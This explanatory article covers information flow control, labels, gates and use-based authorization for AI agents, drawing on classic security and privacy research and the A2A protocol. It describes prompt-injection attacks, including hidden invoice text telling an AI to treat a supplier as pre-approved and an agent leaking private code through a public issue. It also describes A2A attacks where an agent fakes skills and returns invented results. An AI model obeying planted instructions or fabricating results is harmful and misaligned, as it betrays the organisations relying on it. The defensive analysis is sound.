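# Information flow control and use-based authorization in multi-agent AI systems

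## Where an input came from and what it is used for

Information flow control is a family of computer security methods in which a system attaches labels to data, carries those labels over to everything computed from the data, and checks them before acting on the data or sending it anywhere. Researchers worked out the basic ideas in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely for military and time-shared computers. Security engineers now apply them to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by choosing and calling tools or other agents. Use-based authorization is a looser name for related rules that depend on what the recipient of the data is about to do with it: quote it, calculate with it, obey it, or treat it as somebody's approval.

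Both matter when agents hand work to each other. Suppose a company runs two agents. One reads incoming mail and the other can make bank transfers. A supplier writes that an invoice for 8,200 euros is due, and asks the company to pay it into a new bank account. The mail-reading agent passes this on to the payments agent, which could use the email in at least five ways:

1. quote it in a summary of the week's invoices;
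2. match the amount to a purchase order;
3. set the payee account of a transfer from it;
4. decide to pay because of it;
5. count it as the approval that the company requires for a transfer.

Quoting the email is harmless, but if the email could count as approval, any supplier could approve its own bills. The text and the sender are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the sender must give the same result for all five uses.

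### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The best-known danger in such an email is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in data so that a model reading it follows it as an instruction. A line in white type at the foot of the invoice might tell any AI system reading it to treat the supplier as pre-approved. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments they process. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, contrasts this with older technology. Processors can mark a region of memory as data that must never run as code, and database programmers can send a query separately from the text a user typed. For language models, developers have tried putting markers around the untrusted text and training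 detectors for embedded instructions, but according to the paper, persistent attackers have got past both.

An attacker may be able to get private material without stealing a password. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an engineering article on labels for agents, describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants. A malicious user opens an issue (a request or bug report) in a public code repository and asks for material from a private one. An agent working for an employee who has access to both repositories reads the issue and posts the private material as a public comment.

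Forbidding agents from following any instruction they come across during a task would severely limit them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that tool descriptions and add-on skills are instructions that an agent encounters mid-task and is supposed to follow. It is also hard to establish where such an instruction came from, whereas a script on a web page usually comes from an explicit address.

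An attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can also steal the 8,200 euros without injecting any instruction to an AI system, by sending an ordinary email that gives a false account number. A payments agent that treats the email strictly as data will still copy that number into the transfer.

In either case the attacker uses the payments agent's authority. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its authority induces it to use that authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing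 file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing the billing file by name leaves other sensitive files exposed, including those that nobody has created yet. Tymshare's general rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each new clause either made a secure program insecure or broke a legitimate one. Hardy concludes that the problem arose because the compiler acted on authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the staff's permission for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it "had no way of expressing these intents". The remedy he came to favour is the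 capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no such token to give the compiler.

In the invoice case, the account number corresponds to the file name. An outsider supplies it, and the payments agent has the authority to send money there. A fix following Hardy's approach would let the agent pay "the account on file for this supplier" but not enter an account number itself.

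### Access control and information flow control

Access control determines who may read, change or run what. The company can bar the supplier from the banking system and the payments agent from the inbox, but the supplier's text still reaches the bank. The mail-reading agent is allowed to read the inbox and send messages to the payments agent, which is allowed to make transfers, so every step is permitted. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning criticized most access control mechanisms for governing immediate access to an object while ignoring the paths along which information can then travel.

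*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by Kenneth Biba at MITRE for the US Air Force, deals with bad data getting in, whereas Denning was concerned with secrets getting out. It separates direct threats, such as one program overwriting another's files, from indirect ones, in which a program relies on data that a malicious program has prepared. It compares the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poison in someone's food. To guard against indirect threats, a system has to determine at each access where the data originally came from and how it got there.

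Labels are meant to supply that knowledge. In Microsoft's description, the system labels every piece of data an agent takes in, carries the labels over to whatever the agent produces, and checks them before each tool call to decide whether to allow the call, block it or ask a person. The code that checks the labels, called a gate, is ordinary deterministic software outside the model, so an attacker who manipulates the model does not automatically get past it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for such a gate whether a bad action comes from an attacker, a model's own error or a misaligned goal. Its eleven case studies of attacks on real agents all involve a breach of secure information flow, though the cases were chosen to support that argument.

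A label has two parts. Integrity records how far the data may be trusted, and confidentiality records who may receive it. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) uses only two values for each part: trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. The two parts need separate scales, as MITRE's example of a database of transport routes shows, because many programs should be able to read the database but very few should be able to change it.

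Now suppose the mail-reading agent writes a note that combines the supplier's email with the company's purchase order. The email is untrusted and the order is trusted. The supplier and the finance department may read the email; finance and purchasing may read the order. The note should take the most restrictive combination, so it is untrusted, and only finance may read it. (Microsoft's own example has the same arithmetic: a reply based on one email readable by Alex and Priya and another readable by Alex and Marco is readable by Alex alone.)

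In Denning's argument for this rule, A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from A-data and B-data together. Two requirements determine ⊕.

- A → A ⊕ B, and likewise B → A ⊕ B. The result must be at least as restricted as each ingredient. Suppose a system allowed the step c := a + b but forbade c := a. Anyone could set b to zero and obtain the forbidden copy.
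- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C. If a place may receive each ingredient, it may receive the mixture, because a program could copy the two in separately and mix them there.

So A ⊕ B is just restrictive enough to cover both inputs. It is called the least upper bound, or join, and a finite set of classes ordered in this way, with a lowest class, is a lattice. A value computed from inputs of classes A₁ to Aₙ may go to a destination of class B only if A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B. For integrity, information may flow from trusted to untrusted but not back, so one untrusted input makes the whole note untrusted.

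Information can also move without being copied. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". Someone who knows that b was initially nonzero can tell from its final value whether a was zero, even when the assignment doesn't run. She calls this an implicit flow. The supplier's email can likewise affect the payments agent's transfer without any of its words appearing there. The agent could fill every field from company records and still send the transfer today because the email said the matter was urgent.

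In an ordinary program, a checker can find the condition "a = 0" in the code and apply its label to everything that depends on it. A language model has no such line to inspect, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists disentangling inputs inside a model as an open research problem. The cautious approach is to treat everything an agent writes as derived from everything it has read.

MITRE's report worked out the cost of that caution in 1977. Under its "low-water mark" policy a program's integrity level drops to the lowest level of anything it reads:

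new level of program = min(old level of program, level of the data read)

The program may then change only things at or below its own level. The report proves that under this policy, no chain of programs can move data to a place of higher integrity than where it started. It also acknowledges that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lock itself out of the files it needs and regain access only by being restarted. A payments agent under this policy that read one supplier's email could make no more transfers until someone restarted it. Microsoft's experimental support for labels in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, still uses this idea, keeping one running label for the agent's whole context and updating it with every tool result.

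### Noninterference, endorsement and declassification

The strictest thing one could ask of a system's information flows has a precise definition, due to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. The definition amounts to a deletion test. Take any history w of commands, and let P(w) be the same history with every command from the first group struck out. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees at the end. Noninterference holds if

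out(w, u) = out(P(w), u)

for every history w and every user u in the second group. For the invoice, one would run the company's week as it happened and then run it again with the supplier's email deleted. If the bank receives the same transfers both times, and would do so for any other email and any other week, then outside email does not interfere with payments.

Hardly any company wants complete noninterference, because emailing an invoice is pointless if no outside email can ever affect a transfer. Askarov and Myers call noninterference too rigid in practice, because many programs that people consider secure have to violate it in limited ways. One kind of exception is declassification, an authorized decision to release restricted data to someone whom its label excludes. For example, the company might tell the supplier which line of the confidential purchase order the invoice fails to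 match. Another is endorsement, an authorized decision to let low-integrity data influence a protected action, meaning one with consequences that somebody has to authorize, such as a transfer. The company might endorse the figure of 8,200 euros once the gate has found the same figure in the purchase order.

The two exceptions interact. Askarov and Myers imagine a service that withholds new data until an embargo ends, comparing the time of each request with the embargo time. If requesters supply the request time themselves, they can get the data early by lying, so a weakness in integrity causes a leak. Under a more permissive policy, the requester may name any time in the past. The program then checks that the claimed time is in the past before endorsing it and deciding whether to release the data.

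A badly specified check can permit more than it appears to. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort release rules by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. One of their examples is a rule that lets a shop release at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. The rule limits what is released but not who controls the release, so an attacker who can choose the digits can request different ones on different purchases and obtain the whole number. They treat endorsement as the integrity counterpart of declassification, and it can have a similar gap. If the company endorses any invoice amount under 10,000 euros, it limits the size of each invoice but not how many the supplier can send.

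### Three rules for one email

With these ideas in hand, compare three rules that the company might adopt for the payments agent.

| Use of the email | "Trust messages from internal agents" | "Let nothing derived from outside email reach the payments agent" | A rule that differs by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting it in a summary | Allows | Wrongly blocks: a quotation moves no money | Allows, with the supplier named as the source |
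| Matching the amount to a purchase order | Allows | Wrongly blocks: someone has to check the figure by hand | Allows, if the order comes from the company's own records |
| Setting the payee account | Wrongly allows: whoever wrote the email chooses where the money goes | Blocks | Blocks, unless the account is the one on file or an employee has confirmed the change by phoning a known number |
| Deciding to pay | Wrongly allows: an email alone can set off a transfer | Blocks, and so wrongly stops genuine invoices from starting a payment | Lets the email open a payment request; the transfer also needs a matching order and an approval |
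| Counting as approval | Wrongly allows: the supplier approves its own bill | Blocks | Blocks; only a named employee can approve |

Trusting internal agents fails here even though the mail-reading agent is honest and did send the message. The rule checks only the immediate sender, but the problem began with the email that agent read. Even a perfectly secure link between the two agents would not prevent this failure. It is a case of boundary laundering, in which data that one agent treats as untrusted reaches a second agent as a trusted instruction.

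The ban on outside email restricts data according to its origin, as information flow control does, and it stops the theft. It also stops the quotation and the comparison, which were never dangerous. Invoices still have to be paid, so an employee will eventually copy the details from the email into the payments system by hand. Retyping removes the label, and the false account number is then recorded under a trusted person's name.

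The rule that differs by use avoids these errors only by relying on things outside the email: an accurate register of suppliers' accounts, purchase orders that outsiders cannot edit, and an employee who actually makes the phone call. But it rarely needs the employee. Microsoft objects that having people approve every consequential action scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. An employee who is alerted only to changed bank accounts has a better chance of noticing a strange one.

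### The two kinds of rule as functions

The difference is easier to see in symbols. A source rule permits or forbids an input according to its provenance, the record of where the data came from and what it was derived from:

S(source) = allow or block

A use rule takes more into account:

U(source, use, argument, conditions) = allow, block or ask a person

Here "use" is an entry from a list such as the five above. "Argument" is the value the input would put into the action, such as the new account number. "Conditions" are facts the gate can check elsewhere, such as the account on file. The payee row of the table is then: U(outside email, set payee, account x, conditions) = allow if x is the account on file or an employee has confirmed x, and block otherwise.

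A source rule is the special case of U in which the last three inputs make no difference. Many real policies fall between a source rule and one that uses every input. Microsoft's example policy that untrusted data can never influence a consequential action depends on a label, which records something about the source, and on the kind of action, which roughly describes the use. The two kinds of rule are therefore compatible, and most systems for agents mix them.

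A use rule cannot drop the source altogether. Suppose the rule were U(use, argument, conditions), and the finance director wrote to the payments agent, "Pay this invoice today, 8,200 euros, to the account below." The supplier's email contains the same sentence with the same account number. The use is the same, since both texts would make the agent decide to pay, and so are the argument and the company's records. The gate must therefore allow both or refuse both. Allowing both lets anyone who can get a sentence in front of the agent give it orders, while refusing both prevents the director from giving orders too. Adding a condition such as "the director has asked for this" would bring the source back into the rule, because it is a fact about who sent the request. An agent's grant, the authority that a user or organisation has given it for a task, always comes from somebody in particular.

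Rules of this second kind have no settled name. "Use-based authorization" is not an established term in the AI literature, and writers variously use "usage control", "purpose restriction" (limits on what personal data may be used for), "decision role", "intent-based authorization" and "integrity policy". These terms do not all mean the same thing, so it is safer to keep each author's term when describing that author's system.

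A rule about what an input may be used for requires a list of uses, a way to observe them, and conditions for each. Uses that are listed separately can overlap in practice. For example, the company might list matching an invoice's amount to a purchase order and deciding whether to pay the invoice as two uses, but if the payments agent pays every invoice whose amount matches, they are in effect one use.

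Observing how an agent used an input is harder. A gate can compare the payee field of a proposed transfer with the email, but it cannot tell from the transfer why the agent decided to send it, or whether the agent treated the email as an approval. This is another case of Denning's implicit flow. Better logs only partly solve the problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, separates the record of what influenced an outcome from the record of what evidence supports it, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. Even if a log established that the email led to the transfer, the company would still have to ask whether the email was a good enough reason.

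One option is to require the agent to declare what it is using an input for, for example by refusing any transfer that lacks an approval's reference number. Tymshare tried a similar approach, adding a system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using for each file. Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and that the scheme did not obviously extend to permissions for anything other than files.

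Somebody has to write the conditions before the gate can apply them. This is manageable for a phone app, because the app does a fixed set of things and its developer can list the permissions once. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, often underspecified, and the task changes as the work goes on. The finance department may know the conditions for paying an invoice, but the director's instruction to the agent may not include them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats turning such an instruction into an enforceable policy as an unsolved problem. Even if a gate enforces its policy perfectly, the policy can fail to capture what the user meant.

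## Use restrictions on personal data before AI agents

Privacy law restricted data by its use long before AI agents handled email. HIPAA, the main US law on medical information, lets a hospital use a medical record without the patient's authorization only for listed purposes, such as treatment and billing. Hospitals therefore need rules like "this record may be used for treatment but not for marketing", and researchers have been trying to make computers enforce such rules since the early 2000s.

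A policy that allows personal data to be used "only for treatment" and "not for marketing" combines two kinds of rule, which Tschantz, Datta and Wing distinguish in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*. The first is an exclusivity rule, which forbids every purpose except those it lists. The second is a prohibitive rule, which forbids only the purpose it names. To apply either rule, someone must determine the purpose of an action. If a nurse opens the record of a patient with diabetes and writes to her recommending a new glucose meter sold by the hospital's own pharmacy, the letter could be good care, advertising, or both.

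### Usage control

Under traditional access control, a nurse who has the right to read a record keeps that right until somebody revokes it. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed a broader model, usage control or UCON, in which the system decides at the moment someone tries to use the data and can go on deciding while the use continues. The decision can depend on three kinds of test:

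- **Authorizations** compare attributes of the user with attributes of the data, such as a job role, a security label or a prepaid balance.
- **Obligations** are things the user has to do, such as agreeing to share a usage log before playing a song, or keeping an advertisement open while logged in.
- **Conditions** are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day, the user's location or whether the system is under attack.

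A hospital might let a nurse open a patient's record if she belongs to the patient's care team (an authorization), has entered a reason (an obligation) and is using a hospital computer (a condition). If she leaves the team while the record is open, an ongoing check can close it.

The use itself can also change attributes. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, Alice belongs to a music library that charges a dollar an hour. The system checks her membership before she starts and adds the playing time to her log when she stops. If she were spending prepaid credit, the system would have to deduct it as the music played and keep checking that some was left. Park and Sandhu classify such cases by the kind of test, by whether the test happens before or during use, and by when attributes change (never, before, during or after use). That gives 24 combinations, of which they keep 16. They drop cases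 where attributes change during use but the test happens only before it, since the change could only affect a later request. They also drop cases where a condition changes attributes, because conditions by definition don't change attributes.

*Specifying a Usage Control System* lists continuous control, obligations and concurrency as reasons usage control policies are hard to specify. For instance, if Alice plays music on two devices at once, the policy has to determine which device can use the last of her credit.

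UCON has a more basic gap for the medical record, because its rights are operations such as viewing and modifying. The hospital therefore has to translate "treatment" into roles, promises and circumstances. The reason the nurse types in is only her claim. Park and Sandhu recognize the patient as an "identifiee", a person whom the data identifies and who has rights over it, but their core model covers only decisions about the person seeking access.

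### Attaching purposes to the data

Researchers at Purdue University based access control on purpose instead. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection* (Bertino, Li and Byun) observes that privacy policies concern which data is used for which purposes, rather than which users perform which actions. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) extends a model in which each data element carries a statement of its intended use. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li) explains that an element can have several permitted purposes and also explicit prohibitions. A record can therefore permit use for treatment and prohibit use for marketing.

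In this approach, the database infers the purpose of each request from the user's role and grants access if it matches the data's purpose. The nurse gets the record because nursing is a treatment role, but the database does not control what she then writes to the patient. Tschantz and colleagues object that the method does not explain how to decide which purposes belong to a role, and that people in a role can do things unrelated to its purpose. They accept that it suits hospitals that let physicians open any record, because a refusal in an emergency could be dangerous. Later versions are more flexible. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) adds purposes that the policy permits only under certain conditions, and checks the purpose of access against the user's attributes and the context. But *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in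 Privacy Policies* (2013), a thesis from the University of Calgary, found that the literature mostly treated purposes as "opaque labels with little or no semantics", which means a database can match the word "treatment" on a request to the same word on a record without any account of what treatment is.

Use-based privacy governs how data is used after it leaves the database. A policy travels with the data and authorizes only some uses. Such policies are usually reactive: the permissions change when a program transforms the data or when some event occurs. A hospital might restrict records to treatment but let researchers have a count of diabetic patients computed from thousands of them. If a patient withdraws consent, her record might be excluded from the next count. Under the join rule for labels, the count would be at least as restricted as the records, and releasing it would require a separate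 declassification, whereas a reactive policy can authorize the release from the start.

The policy is useful only if whoever receives the data respects it. In *SGX Enforcement of Use-Based Privacy*, Birrell, Gjerdrum and colleagues (2018) investigated whether a system could enforce use-based policies when some of the services handling the data are adversarial. They used SGX, a feature of Intel processors that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine. In *User-Controlled Privacy*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2024) let the users of a web application write the policies themselves. In their example, a user forbids any marketing use of her tweet and allows analytics only by one named company. Users can also give or revoke consent while using the application. The system tracks labels through the application and checks the policy at run time. Hublet and colleagues used a proof assistant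 to verify their proofs that the system enforces policies correctly, and ported three existing applications to it.

To enforce a use restriction that mentions marketing, someone has to decide which activities count as marketing. In a method by Hayati and Abadi, programmers label each unit of code with its purpose, and the compiler rejects any program in which data marked for one purpose can reach code marked for another. Tschantz, Datta and Wing write in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* that this earlier method assumes programmers can already tell what a function is for and gives them no formal guidance.

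People formalizing whole laws have also struggled with purpose. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends what kind of information to whom, about whom, and on what terms. For example, a doctor may properly receive a diagnosis from a patient but not pass it to her employer. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a logic, informed by this theory, that its developers used to produce the first complete formalization of the HIPAA Privacy Rule. Their algorithm checks a hospital's logs against the law. It automatically settles clauses such as those about timing, but leaves clauses about purposes and beliefs for somebody to check "by other means".

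### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing define an action as being for a purpose if the person chooses it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The plan must not include any action that the person could leave out, with everything else fixed, and still serve the purpose equally well. The action does not have to succeed, since a treatment that fails is still treatment. It does not have to be necessary either. If a physician can reach a diagnosis either by sending a record to a specialist or by ordering an MRI scan, neither step is necessary, but whichever one he chooses is for diagnosis.

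Tschantz and colleagues tested this against ordinary usage in a survey with 187 usable responses. Participants read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the specialist failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule, almost as many as when the treatment worked (97%). When he only wanted to cut the hospital's costs, 71% said he had broken the rule, even though the specialist cured the patient. The researchers acknowledge that stating the case worker's plan outright may have prompted people to think in terms of plans. An auditor has to work from the case worker's actions, without such a statement.

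To make the definition precise, they model the hospital as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of planning under uncertainty. It consists of:

- a set of states, such as "X-ray taken, diagnosis unclear";
- a set of actions;
- a function t(s, a), giving the probability of each next state after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less.

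The purpose enters through the reward. For a purpose p, the number rₚ(s, a) measures how far the action serves p. A strategy σ assigns an action to every state, and its value from state s is

V(σ, s) = rₚ(s, σ(s)) + γ Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever comes next. A strategy is optimal for p if no other strategy has a higher value from any state.

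An optimal strategy can include pointless actions, such as sending the record to a specialist after the physician has a diagnosis, because they neither increase nor reduce the total reward. The model therefore adds an action, Stop, and discards any optimal strategy that continues where another optimal strategy would have stopped. The remaining strategies are the plans for p.

### One log, two purposes

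The main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He takes a patient's X-ray and sends her record to his practice. He says the referral was for treatment, but an auditor suspects it was for profit.

In the model, the X-ray gives him an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise he needs his practice's test, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 for treatment. For profit, each referral is worth 9 and nothing else counts. With γ set at 0.9 for illustration, his options after taking the X-ray have these values:

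| X-ray | Next action | Value for treatment | Value for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose at once | 12 | 0 |
| Clear | Send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 9 |
| Unclear | Send the record | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | 9 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 | 0 |

If the X-ray was clear and the log shows a referral, the auditor has caught the physician, because nobody planning only for treatment would delay the diagnosis. If the X-ray was unclear, the log reads "took X-ray, sent record". A physician would take those same steps whether planning for treatment or for profit, so the auditor cannot tell from the log which it was. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

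(They illustrate it with a longer log that ends in a diagnosis. With the rewards they give, that log does not quite fit profit, since a physician who cared only about referral fees would gain nothing by finishing the diagnosis. A small fee for delivering one would restore the ambiguity.)

In general, let L be the set of behaviours that could have produced the log, and N(p) the set that someone planning for p might show. The auditor checks whether the two overlap:

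- If L ∩ N(treatment) is empty, the physician broke the rule "only for treatment".
- If L ∩ N(profit) is empty, he obeyed the rule "not for profit".
- If the sets overlap, the rule in question remains unsettled.

An auditor can prove that someone broke an exclusivity rule but cannot prove that they followed it. For a prohibitive rule, the auditor can prove compliance but not a breach. Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating logs that are consistent with the forbidden purpose but not with the permitted one. They think the remaining uncertainty does little harm, because a physician whose actions are all consistent with treatment is at worst acting correctly with an improper motive.

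That reassurance depends on the numbers in the model. Suppose a second opinion raised the value of the diagnosis from 12 to 14. Sending a clear X-ray would then be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, more than the 12 for diagnosing at once, so the referral would count as treatment instead of a violation. The formal method replaces the question of what the physician intended with the question of how much a second opinion is worth, which a hospital can at least debate before any particular case comes up.

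The same calculation can also be used to write rules in advance. Tschantz and colleagues simulated physicians with access to a regional store of records, who could either read the record of someone they might never meet or study the medical literature. If a patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to seek treatment, reading her record counted as treatment only if it improved her care about 9,700 times as much as studying improved the care of patients in general. The store's managers could therefore tell physicians not to open a record unless they have some reason to expect the patient.

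The method requires a model of everything the physician could have done, as well as a log of what he did. A simulation that tracked only the physician's last three actions already had 16,250 states, and a single audit took between 4 and 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. The method also assumes that people plan perfectly, which its developers admit is an unrealistically high standard. To audit compliance with the EU's data protection law, Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt equate a purpose with a business process. This avoids modelling what anyone was planning, but the organization has to describe its processes.

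Auditing how someone uses information is harder than auditing their actions, because the auditor can't observe the use directly. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing consider an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing, even though every record it looks up includes gender. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with everyone. A network that ignores gender would show the third, because it expects a score of only 6 from either of the others. If the network instead shows women the advertisement that scores 9 with them, the auditor can infer that it used their gender.

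The formal version treats observations that differ only in gender as identical and finds the best plan for an agent that cannot tell them apart. Under the strict, "cognitive" definition, the agent must actually have planned that way. The weaker, "behaviorist" definition requires only that its actions be consistent with such a plan. The audit uses the weaker definition because an auditor cannot inspect the agent's planning. Tschantz and colleagues intend the model to cover people, organizations and any "artificially intelligent computer" that pursues a purpose.

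### What a run-time monitor can enforce

An audit finds misuse afterwards. To prevent it, something has to watch the system and step in. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program takes and can only halt the program before a bad one. Such a policy has to meet three requirements:

1. It judges each run on its own. A system satisfies the policy exactly when every one of its runs passes the same test.
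2. If a partial run fails the test, every continuation of it fails too. The monitor can't let a bad start go in the hope that the program will make up for it, since the program might end there.
3. Every run that fails does so after finitely many steps. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to halt it.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Schneider's example is "no message after reading a file". The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file, and if it has, the monitor halts the program when it next tries to send a message. Given a model of the hospital, the planning test for visible actions is also a safety property, because once the physician has sent a clear X-ray, nothing he does later can make the log consistent with treatment.

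The rule "the hospital must eventually delete the record" fails the third requirement because the hospital could always delete the record later. A thirty-day deadline makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce it, because it can't stop the thirtieth day from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined the theory to handle such cases by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe.

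Information flow fails the first requirement. Suppose a clinic's policy is that someone who sees the post must learn nothing about a patient's diagnosis, and compare three mailing systems:

| System | Patient with diabetes | Patient without diabetes | Does the post reveal the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to everyone | Letter | Letter | No |
| Write to no one | No letter | No letter | No |
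| Write to diabetics only | Letter | No letter | Yes |

A monitor that judges runs one at a time has to accept a run in which a person has diabetes and gets a letter, or it would interfere with the harmless system that writes to everyone. It also has to accept a run in which a person has no diabetes and gets no letter, or it would interfere with the system that writes to no one. The third system, which writes only to people with diabetes, produces only these two runs, so the monitor accepts it too, even though its letters reveal who has diabetes. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs. Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test likewise compares two runs.

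*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named policies of this more general kind "hyperproperties". An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the system's complete set of runs is one of those sets. Removing runs from a system never breaks an ordinary property, but it can break a hyperproperty. For example, the paper describes a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. Removing every run except those that output the secret leaves a system that always leaks. Halting programs removes runs, so a careless monitor could in principle create a leak.

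Many working systems nonetheless use monitors to control information flow. Schneider explains that these monitors enforce a stricter policy that is a safety property and rules out the forbidden flow. For example, a clinic could forbid its staff to send any letter after opening a patient's record. That would keep diagnoses out of the post, but it would also stop a nurse who had opened the record from sending an appointment reminder. MITRE's low-water mark policy makes the same tradeoff, since it penalizes a program for reading data that the program may never use. A stricter policy always risks forbidding harmless runs, and Schneider points out that in the extreme case it forbids all of them.

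Other methods examine more than one run. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal languages for stating such policies and algorithms for checking and monitoring them. A compiler can also analyze everything a program might do before it runs. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2021) presents a programming language whose type checker does this for programs that make authorization decisions, and proves that attackers cannot subvert the authorization in a program that passes. But a type checker needs the program's code, and Tschantz and colleagues note that the system under audit may be a person, whose behaviour the auditor can only watch.

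## Signed messages between agents: what proof of origin establishes

A company whose agents work with another firm's agents is in much the same position as the hospital's auditor. It can't inspect the other firm's code and can only watch what that firm's agents send. It can at least establish who sent each message by requiring a digital signature. The sender computes the signature from the message's exact text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that text and that nobody has changed it since.

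The two source rules in the invoice example were crude because one trusted every internal agent and the other banned all outside email. A stronger source rule would give each agent its own key and require a signature on every message. The payments agent would make a transfer only if the request came with a credential traceable to someone entitled to spend the company's money. The credential would include limits, such as "up to 10,000 euros, to suppliers on file", and an agent passing it on could tighten those limits but not loosen them. A supplier's email would carry no credential, so it could not authorize a transfer by itself, whatever it said.

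Parts of this scheme exist. Under the IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, agents sign every request, so each one carries proof of who sent it. However, *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for credentials whose permissions narrow as agents pass them on, cites a 2025 scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers that provide tools to agents.

### A delegated request over A2A

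Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different organizations find each other and delegate tasks to each other. Google introduced it in April 2025, the Linux Foundation took over its governance that June, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. By design, the agents don't reveal their reasoning or tools to each other.

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an article from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, follows one request from start to finish. An engineer asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to find out why an online checkout has slowed down and fix it if that is safe.

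1. The orchestrator finds a specialist agent and downloads its Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills, address and authentication requirements. If the card is signed, the orchestrator can check whose key signed it and that nobody has altered it.
2. The orchestrator authenticates itself to the specialist, which now knows that it is dealing with the orchestrator. Nothing in the protocol tells it about the engineer.
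3. The orchestrator sends a message describing the work, and the specialist opens a task with its own identifier. The message has no field for naming the operation, so the specialist has to infer it from the text.
4. The specialist reads logs through a tool server, which can check the name of each tool against its policy.
5. Restarting the payments service would fix the problem, but the policy requires a person's approval. The specialist marks its task "authorization required". The orchestrator does the same with its own task, and the request reaches the engineer.
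6. The engineer approves, and a credential for the restart goes to the specialist.
7. The tool server checks the credential, checks its policy again and restarts the service.

Some of this is still a plan. A2A specifies the pause in step 5 but leaves it to others to define what the credential in step 6 covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has not yet settled on a format for that credential or connected its approval rules to A2A's pause.

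After verifying the signature on the card in step 1, a client still has to decide whether it trusts the organization behind the key, as Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a correctly signed card can also contain false claims about an agent's abilities, or instructions meant to influence the orchestrator that reads it.

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, looked for attacks that work even when everyone follows the protocol and turns on all its optional protections. They used language models to help convert the specification into a formal model of 37 states, then searched it for weaknesses. About a quarter of the candidates failed expert review, which left eleven. In one of them, an agent advertises a skill it doesn't have, receives confidential data for a task and returns invented results. In another, an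 authenticated client that knows the identifier of someone else's conversation adds messages that influence the answers the other client gets.

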